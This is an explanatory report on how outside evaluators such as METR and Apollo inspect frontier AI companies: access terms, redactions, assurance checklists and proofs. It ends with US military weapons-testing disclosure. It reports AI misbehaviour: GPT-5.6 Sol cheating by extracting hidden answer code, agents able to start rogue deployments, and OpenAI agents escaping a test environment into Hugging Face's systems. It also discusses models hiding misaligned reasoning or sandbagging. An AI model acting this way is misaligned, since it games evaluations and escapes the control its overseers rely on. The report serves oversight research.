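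This time the redactions did hamper readers. They limited how precisely METR could describe the speedup, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that they covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. That is a good reason, but the redactions still leave the public with METR's verdict and only part of the evidence for it.

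### The Frontier Risk Report

Those reviews all started from a document that Anthropic had written. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR made its own assessment of whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) could cause serious harm inside the companies that built them. The assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies let METR test their most capable internal models. They also gave it information about the models' design and training, how their staff used agents, and how they monitored those agents. They privately reported incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

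METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from a company actively investigating, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. An outsider could hardly have reached these conclusions, because they depend on evidence about unreleased models and the companies' internal defences.

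According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve what non-public evidence METR disclosed. Readers can therefore check the findings only against facts that the companies were willing to release.

METR also had to trust the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' written reasoning to look legible. If a company were wrong about that, the reasoning would be a less reliable guide to what its model was doing. METR could learn of private incidents only if a company had noticed them and chose to share them, so it could not measure how often agents misbehave. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors agents there, but METR describes no similar work at the other three companies.

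The findings also went out of date quickly. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It suggests repeating these company-wide assessments periodically, instead of assessing each model when it is released.

### Taking a developer's word

Some facts about a model are almost impossible for a tester to discover. If a developer had trained a model to do badly on dangerous tasks, the model's low scores would look like those of a model that lacked the ability. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions about the model for the company to confirm or deny. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

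The public did not see the exact wording. Lucas Sato of METR wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR's published report omitted details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He added that the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

METR used the same approach for a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and published a summary of OpenAI's assurances. The right-hand column below gives reasons why some of these assurances matter.

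| What OpenAI told METR | What could go wrong if it were untrue |
|---|---|
| Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities | The model could be more capable than its scores suggest |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Its written reasoning could look innocent when it wasn't |
| METR had received any tools or techniques known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI's staff could get much more out of the model than METR did |
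| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | METR could be publishing a result that OpenAI knew to be wrong |
| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work | The model could have easy opportunities to sabotage that work |

METR assumed OpenAI's statements were true and had "not independently verified" them. Its conclusion that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or escaping human control therefore depends on OpenAI being honest and knowing the facts about its own model.

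An honest company can get the facts wrong. In 2025, Anthropic answered a similar checklist that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the text that people monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

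METR has tried to make such assurances harder to fake. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By the time it published, it had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

A checklist is still better than silence, because it is much easier to show later that a company was wrong if it confirmed a specific statement. But readers should treat the answers as the company's testimony, not as METR's observations.

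### Good access and no reliable number

For a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version described as "railfree", access to the model's unedited chain of thought, a guide to running the model, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR still could not produce a reliable figure for the main thing it set out to measure (METR, 2026).

That was the model's time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, on one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same software, and the measured time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

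| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The last estimate is at least 24 times the first. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by contrast, counting cheating as success raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem, because METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

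METR considered none of the three estimates robust. More access to the model would not necessarily have helped, because the weakness was in the tasks. When a model cheats on a task, the record of how it cheated may not show whether it could have done the task honestly.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion again had better support than the headline measurement. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions.

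### How far these cases generalise

All the risk-report reviews described here concern Anthropic, which volunteered for them. A company that invites a reviewer probably has, or thinks it has, less to hide than one that refuses. METR's finding that Anthropic's redactions in 2025 were justified is therefore poor evidence about the redactions of a company that no outsider has checked, and the August 2026 report shows that the finding is not conclusive even about Anthropic's own redactions.

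METR's other work has a similar bias. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its evaluation reports. Twelve were partnerships, all covering models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). METR takes no payment for this work, but it depends on companies for access and for free use of their models. A company that disliked a review could decline the next one.

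The companies' control over publication could also skew the record by keeping harsher reviews from appearing. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's reviews of March and May 2026, but METR was free to say publicly that it was conducting them, so a missing review would have been conspicuous. The May review was published even though it found the company's evidence inadequate.

The depth of the reviews varies too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and call their review "relatively lightweight". METR's assessment of research speed at the same company drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and on staff interviews. Both count as outside reviews, but the second could catch errors that the first would have had to take on trust. (The new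 terms on which companies admit evaluators, announced in the autumn of 2026, are a separate matter.)

The kinds of error that METR found carry over best to other companies, since none of them depends on anything peculiar to Anthropic. Any developer could give staff a survey with no box for "very unlikely", misremember how it trained a model, or leave an experiment's flaws out of a report without marking the omission. METR found these problems at a company that was cooperating and answering its questions. Outsiders can't check for them at companies that don't, and there is no reason to expect fewer there.

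## On what terms can outside evaluators inspect and publish?

METR could compare Anthropic's public and private reports only because Anthropic had agreed to show it both. Agreements like this set what an evaluator may see, for how long, and what they may tell the public. Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually write a separate contract for each evaluator and that the public rarely sees the terms. The main terms of several such agreements became public in October and November 2026, so readers can compare them.

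### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time.

One scale of model access runs from none before release, through black-box and grey-box, to white-box. Even with black-box access, evaluators may have more access than customers. The developer may let them read the model's unedited reasoning, switch off the filters, or question a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Grey-box access also lets them see some internal values, such as log-probabilities, and train the model further on their own examples.

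Log-probabilities save evaluators a lot of work when an answer is rare. Suppose a model gives each word of a dangerous ten-word reply a 40 percent chance, given the words before it. The whole reply has a chance of 0.4<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who can only read answers would need about 10,000 tries, on average, to see it once. An evaluator who can see the log-probabilities can calculate that chance in one pass through the model, but she has to think of the reply first, and other wordings may be just as dangerous.

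The information may concern training data, the set-up of the finished product, the company's own tests or its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues grade each kind as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For the company's own tests, a minimal disclosure is a yes-or-no assurance, such as OpenAI's statement that it knew of nothing contradicting METR's results. A substantial disclosure adds methods and margins of error, and a comprehensive one includes full internal reports and transcripts.

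Time is often the scarcest of the three. The EU's code of practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run the tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses. They seldom have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, so deep access to a model may be largely wasted in such a short evaluation.

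Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. The last column of the table below shows what an evaluator with enough time could conclude at each level.

| Level | Model | Information | What she could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | That the model has a dangerous ability or weakness, if she finds one. Finding none is weak evidence |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Roughly how likely a particular bad answer is, and whether further training brings out a hidden ability |
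| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | With more confidence than at AL2, that an ability is probably absent, and whether the company's own tests support its claims |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when a model is a step change or when the decision to release it depends on the result. They also match the levels to three phrases in the EU code, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it.

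### Levels of assurance

An evaluator with complete access to a model can still be badly misled, for instance if the company gives her the wrong version. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, the highest level evaluators had reached by January 2026, an auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her, and her conclusions are mostly limited to one system. At AAL-2 she sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole. She could then assess risks that no test of a single model would reveal, such as staff using an unreleased model carelessly. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

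AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, an auditor could be sure that the company had not deceived her about anything important. At lower levels, her findings hold only if the records she saw were genuine and reasonably complete.

A correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and want each audit to expire automatically when those conditions change.

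### The agreements of 2026

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to test the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes deep access, including the company's code, the monitor's prompts and settings, and interviews with about a dozen staff. But the conditions were strict. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (The Straits Times) reports that both researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended.

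In September, between the end of the pilot and that summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

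On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Reuters reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

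OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Its agreement with Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is described in the most detail. thezvi quotes announcements by both parties, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) sets out the limits on Apollo's access.

| | OpenAI's pilot | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
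| People | Two, for three weeks | Six | Six, for four months |
| What they can see | Code, monitor settings, internal documents, some staff | Internal systems, much as the company's risk assessors do | Selected models, including unreleased and partly trained ones; training data; test results; monitoring records; approved staff |
| Outside the agreement | Changes to the monitoring system after 21 July | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Other models, periods and questions; anything OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
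| What the public gets | A broad summary | METR's own assessments | Two reports |
| Who can redact | OpenAI | Anthropic, in narrowly defined categories | OpenAI, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Can the evaluators object in public? | No, they could not even disclose redactions on their own authority | Yes, without revealing what is missing | They can explain how redactions affect their conclusions |

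The companies chose the evaluators. The agreements differ most in the last row. Under the pilot's terms, readers of a summary with no visible gaps couldn't tell whether OpenAI had cut nothing or a great deal. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can tell readers that a passage is missing and that it disagrees with the cut. Readers still don't learn what the passage said, as happened with METR's November review of Anthropic's research speed, but they know to be cautious.

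Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish anything it learned by talking to OpenAI staff unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI's silence is therefore informative, because readers will know that Apollo asked. But if OpenAI does attest, readers must rely on the company's word.

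Few evaluators get terms as good as METR's at Anthropic. Reuters describes three tiers of outside evaluators at the company. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic told Reuters that new evaluators start with fewer rights while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship.

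OpenAI's other three agreements are narrower than its agreement with Apollo, or serve a different purpose:

- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR proposed. In November the two had yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
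- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour. thezvi reports that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two intend a further eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would include how test results affect decisions to release a model.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

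### Why companies set limits

According to Reuters, the companies worry most that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. Charnock and colleagues think this could happen unintentionally, because someone who reviews several companies can't forget at one what they learned at another. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later someone systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either case, but both incidents show that outsiders are interested in what it holds.

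Reuters mentions two precautions under discussion. One is to have company staff observe the evaluators as they work, which could make employees less frank. METR had instead proposed that companies allow private interviews. The other is to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would divide a small pool of experts and make it harder to compare companies. Some evaluators have agreements with more than one company, as METR does with Anthropic and OpenAI.

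Keeping customer data off limits is easier to defend, since customers haven't agreed to let outsiders read their conversations. But it also deprives evaluators of the best evidence of how often safeguards fail in real use. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. That would help, although the evaluator would then depend on the quality of the summary.

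Trade secrets are hard to separate from safety information. For example, the computing-power figure that Anthropic showed METR in 2025 was both commercially sensitive and relevant to safety. Reuters reports that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions.

### What critics object to

Much of the criticism is that the agreements give evaluators less access than OpenAI promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the radio network NPR that the November agreements were very narrow in scope, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her comments and OpenAI's reply that no standards for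 such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

OpenAI has a stronger defence if its agreements are judged against the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that it and other companies signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as linking the agreements to the accord. thezvi thinks they plausibly satisfy it but clearly fall short of what Altman promised. He adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

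A related disagreement is over who should choose the questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. Apollo's work fits this description, since it will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for secretly working against their developer and that models have not attempted this during internal use. Brundage and colleagues, however, want auditors to be able to set their own criteria and widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

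Team size is another weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. (John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.) A small team may have time to read only a fraction of a company's records. If 3 of 1,000 incident records reveal a serious problem and an evaluator reads 100 chosen at random, she has only about a 27 percent chance of seeing at least one of the three (1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>).

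An evaluator's odds of finding something improve greatly if an employee tells her where to look. Talking to staff and reading their messages may therefore help a small team more than another thousand documents. Under the Apollo agreement, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This might well deter employees from reporting something awkward.

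### How trust moves to the evaluator

Readers of an outside evaluator's report have to trust the evaluator's skill and honesty, and they still have to trust the company about anything the evaluator couldn't check. This is usually better than relying on the company alone, as readers of a system card must, because the evaluator has less to gain from favorable results.

Evaluators differ in how financially independent they are from the companies they assess. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in the company under assessment. METR doesn't charge companies, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but thezvi thinks Goodfire's work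 looks more like a contractor's than an assessor's.

A company can also benefit, without anybody being dishonest, by choosing the most lenient of several competent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

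RBC-Ukraine also reports that OpenAI made changes to the final report on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data. The researchers said that the main conclusions stayed the same. Even if they did, the changes could still influence busy readers, who take much of their impression of a report from its tone and emphasis.

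### What technical proofs can show

Hardware or mathematics could replace some of the remaining need to trust people. Charnock and colleagues mention two tools that might give evaluators deeper access without exposing a company's secrets.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The developer loads the model's weights, the evaluator loads her questions, and the enclave releases only the score, so neither sees what the other loaded. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program it ran. To rely on that statement, both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer and must have checked the program beforehand.

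A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private numbers used in it. It usually relies on a cryptographic commitment, a short code that the owner computes from a file and publishes. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the code, and the owner can't later substitute another file, because finding a second one with the same code is practically impossible.

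One published system of this kind, by South and colleagues (2024), lets a developer prove a model's test score while keeping the weights private. For the invented developer whose model answered 20 of 50 pathogen questions correctly, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It translates the model's calculations into a long series of simple equations, with the weights as secret values.
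3. It runs the model on each of the 50 questions and produces a proof that the answer follows from the equations and the committed weights.
4. It packages the proofs with the score of 40 percent and publishes them.
5. Anyone who has the questions can check the package with a short program, without seeing the weights.
6. Later, a customer can ask for a similar proof that an answer she received came from a model with the same commitment.

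The check in step 5 works because the mathematics spreads any error throughout the proof, so looking at a few random places will probably reveal it. If each look has a 50% chance of detecting a false proof, the chance that 20 independent looks all miss it is about one in a million (0.5<sup>20</sup>).

The package would prove that this model gave these answers to these 50 questions, but not that the questions measure danger, that the model had never seen them in training, or that the developer had tried hard to draw out what the model knew. The developer could also disclose results selectively, for example by testing five versions and publishing the proof only for the one with the most reassuring score. Committing to the questions and the danger threshold before the test would at least stop the developer from changing them afterwards.

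The proof also doesn't show which model customers are using. Step 6 would help, but only if the developer supplied a proof with its answers, and producing a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. Charnock and colleagues think these tools will probably have to become more efficient on large calculations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. Until then, an embedded evaluator can do part of this check by hand. If she can see which weights file the company's servers load, she can compute that file's code and compare it with the one in the proof.

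## What does the official record show about US military AI testing?

Outside evaluators can see inside an AI company only with its permission. The US armed forces have less choice about disclosure, because Congress decided in 1983 that someone independent of the services should oversee their weapons testing and report on it every year in a form the public can read. In principle, outsiders should therefore learn more about how missiles are tested than about how chatbots are.

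### Who tests weapons and who reports the results

Test and evaluation is the military's term for gathering and judging evidence on whether a system works and is safe for its intended use. At the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025), developmental testers check a weapon while engineers are still working on it. Operational testers then try it under realistic combat conditions. Operational test results better reflect the fielded system, meaning the weapon or program as troops use it, with its operators, data and connected tools.

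The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing. The law requires the office to check, before mass production, whether weapons are ready for combat, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) traces the test office's origin to rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress, not to the services whose weapons the office evaluates.

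Two former directors think AI makes this work more important. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, point out that AI can behave unpredictably, change as its data change, and give wrong answers with confidence. A demonstration or a contractor's report can make such a system look ready when it would fail under enemy jamming. They also argue that skipping tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits are unknown. They are defending an office they used to run, but their argument doesn't rely on their authority.

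The Pentagon also has a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. It writes guidance and runs a council where parts of the department share information. MeriTalk's *The Pentagon’s Push From Lab to Operational AI* reports that in August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office under its head of research and engineering.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress but doesn't test weapons. Its staff read the agencies' records, interview officials and publish their findings, including an annual assessment of the costliest weapon programmes, now in its 24th edition. These assessments and the test office's annual reports are the public's main sources on how major weapon programmes are doing, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) explains.

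### What strategies and inventories leave out

Most of what the Pentagon publishes specifically about AI describes its intentions. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for building AI weapons responsibly, which stress oversight, verification, "real-time monitoring" and cooperation with allies. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report on KJZZ, quotes Alissa Czyz, the head of a GAO review, as saying that the memo is not a binding instruction. The department later listed 64 efforts to put responsible AI into practice. In January 2026, a memo announced an "AI-first" fighting force, and Hegseth said in a speech that month that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

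Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a program that identifies tanks in drone footage is good enough to use. She can learn from the tenets only that somebody should verify and monitor it, not how many tanks it misses, how many trucks it mistakes for tanks, what weather and terrain the testers tried, what went wrong, or who decided to field it and on what evidence.

A program with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms if its targets are rare. Suppose it finds 95 percent of tanks and wrongly flags 2 percent of other vehicles. If it scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 198, so about two thirds of its alarms will be false. If half the vehicles were tanks, nearly all its alarms would be right. To judge the program, a reader therefore needs both error rates and a rough idea of how common the target is where troops will use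 it, and strategy documents don't contain these figures.

In 2022, GAO examined nine of the Pentagon's AI strategies and plans and found that they lacked full descriptions of resources, investments and the risks of adopting AI.

White papers tend to be even more optimistic. For a report on military AI, MeriTalk surveyed the department's technology managers and found that 95 percent called AI essential to the mission and 97 percent credited generative AI with measurable productivity gains. These figures reflect opinions, and a manager can believe in a gain that nobody has measured. In the same survey, 37 percent named difficulty validating models in classified environments as an obstacle. This finding is more useful here because it suggests that testing is hard in those environments, though it doesn't show how any particular test went.

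Public inventories show which AI systems the government uses, but they cover civilian agencies more fully than military and intelligence agencies. Civilian agencies must list their uses of AI, and GAO counted about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 of the 23 agencies it studied. The White House budget office's rules exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing their uses individually. The Pentagon has kept its own inventory, but GAO found in 2022 that it excluded classified activities.

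By the end of September 2025, agencies also had to publish plans for complying with the White House's AI policy. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 plans, but none from the Pentagon, which said it was working to post its documents later. The government was partly shut down at the time, so readers can infer little from the Pentagon's missing plan.

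### A comparison that a leak made possible

Test reports are a better source, and for 2021 readers can check how much the public version left out. The test office released that year's annual report in January 2022. For the first time, it had also written a fuller version for officials and Congress only, which was unclassified but marked "controlled unclassified information". POGO obtained the restricted version and posted it in March.

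The restricted version had much more about the F-35 fighter, the most expensive weapons programme in US history. The table draws on POGO's *F-35 Program Stagnated in 2021 but DOD Testing Office Hiding Full Extent*, Defense News' *Full weapons tester report highlights F-35 availability, software problems* (2022) and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon restricted known info about F-35 in controversial ‘controlled’ tester report* (2022).

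| Subject | Public version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jets available to fly | A trend: flat for most of 2021, then down | Average of 61 percent against a target of 65; high of 70 in January, low of 53 in September; a table of rates by base |
| Flight time between critical failures, Air Force model | The goal, an arrow for the trend, and "yes" or "no" for whether the jets met it | 11.2 hours against a goal of 20, down from 16.8 the year before |
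| Jets short of spare parts | No figures | 15 percent of the fleet in May, 25 percent by December |
| Jets waiting for an engine | No figures | 38 in one week of June, 52 by late September |
| Unresolved deficiencies | No total | 845, six of them in the most serious category |
| What needed new software | Unspecified deficiencies | Weapons, combining sensor data, communication and navigation, cybersecurity, targeting |
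| Side effects of an update | Not mentioned | Adding one weapon broke functions for a missile that had worked before |
| Charts | Two | Eight |

Readers of the public version could tell that the F-35 was falling short, but not by how much. The goal for the Air Force's jets was 20 flight hours between critical failures, or about 50 failures in 1,000 hours. They averaged 11.2 hours, or about 89 failures, down from 16.8 hours, or about 60 failures, the previous year. The public version showed this drop as an arrow, which would have looked the same if the average had fallen only to 16 hours.

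POGO accused the office of hiding the extent of the problem. Breaking Defense found "no bombshells", because earlier public reports had included the same kinds of figures and officials had discussed the engine shortage in congressional hearings. Both are right, because the subjects were familiar but some of the current numbers, such as the 845 deficiencies, were new to the public. Readers could have collected the rest from hearings and press conferences only if they already knew what to look for.

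Some of the cuts are hard to explain as protection against an enemy. For example, the office withheld the list of weapons that the F-35 can carry, which the Pentagon had already disclosed. Raymond O'Toole, then acting director, said he wanted to give Congress details that adversaries shouldn't see. Dan Grazier of POGO agreed that some facts should be withheld, such as how visible the jet is to radar and exactly where its computers are vulnerable, but argued that the removed passages were mostly embarrassing, not dangerous. Breaking Defense likewise found that the biggest difference between the versions was in broad details about poor performance. That fits selective disclosure, though the harmless material among the cuts suggests that officials also marked some passages carelessly.

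The public version had notes marking missing controlled information in its sections on 22 programmes. Breaking Defense found controlled passages in the restricted version's sections on 58. A reader relying on the notes would therefore have missed 36 of the 58, or about three in five. METR had a similar experience with Anthropic's risk reports, where the unmarked omissions mattered more than the marked ones.

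This evidence is about what gets published, and it doesn't show how well any military AI works. The comparison covers one office's report for one year, and only one aircraft in detail. The passages on software are the closest to AI, because retraining or updating a model can also make it lose an ability it had before. The comparison supports only a modest conclusion for AI, that an official public report can be accurate in direction but omit the size of a problem without noting the omission.

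The Pentagon reversed the policy after complaints from Congress. In January 2023, a spokesman promised a fully public report that would be more like the older ones, according to Military Times. Records requests also filled some gaps. In November 2024, POGO obtained a redacted copy of a February report on six years of F-35 combat testing. Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) describes guns that don't shoot straight and unresolved worries about cyber defences. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* notes that the redactions covered the report's overall conclusions, so readers couldn't see whether the office judged the aircraft fit for combat.

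### Fewer testers and fewer programmes

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink and to drop any work the law didn't require. The reorganisation abolished some units, including one that had handled emerging technologies. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and GAO reports that they had risen to 45 by January 2026. (GAO's breakdown by unit adds up to only 89 posts before the cut, probably because it omits abolished units.)

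Hegseth's memo projected savings of more than $300 million a year and promised gains in readiness and efficiency. In a later speech, he said the Pentagon meant to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations. This is reasonable in principle, because a drone that arrives three years late protects nobody in the meantime, and troops may have stopped using a version of software by the time a long test of it ends. But without good tests, it is hard to know how much risk the Pentagon has accepted.

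The oversight list shrank at the same time:

| Fiscal year | Programmes on the test office's oversight list |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 237 |
| 2022 | 243 |
| 2023 | 266 |
| 2024 | 265 |
| 2025 | 173 |

It would be wrong to blame the staff cuts for the whole drop of 92. Military Times (2026) reports that GAO found several reasons why programmes left the list, including completed tests, cancellations, mergers and the office's own view that it no longer needed to watch them. GAO doesn't offer a count for each reason in its published summary, so outsiders can't tell how many lost their overseer only because nobody was left to do the work. (POGO gives different totals, a fall from 251 to 152, but about the same size of drop.)

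The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, such as electronic warfare. They also lost access to test data for about two months when Hegseth's order stopped work on a nonprofit's contract to manage the data. Cuts to secure workspaces made classified programmes harder to oversee. GAO concluded that the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults had increased, but it did not identify a case where this had happened.

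AI programmes may be especially likely to fall outside the test office's oversight. The law doesn't expressly put fast-track or classified programmes under it, and in February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on the Pentagon's main fast track. Staff worried that the services could use such routes to avoid operational testing. Schmidt and Guertin say the Pentagon increasingly relies on fast-track contracts and special procedures for software. A military version of a commercial model might never appear on the list.

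### The withdrawal of the reports

In 2026 defence officials restricted material from the two main public sources on American weapons, the test office and GAO. On 30 July the test office's director, Amy Henninger, limited access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports to people with a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues only after a background check. Earlier in the year, other officials had blocked publication of GAO's annual report on the F-35 by labelling it controlled unclassified information. According to The Straits Times, this was the first time that had happened since GAO began the series more than 20 years before.

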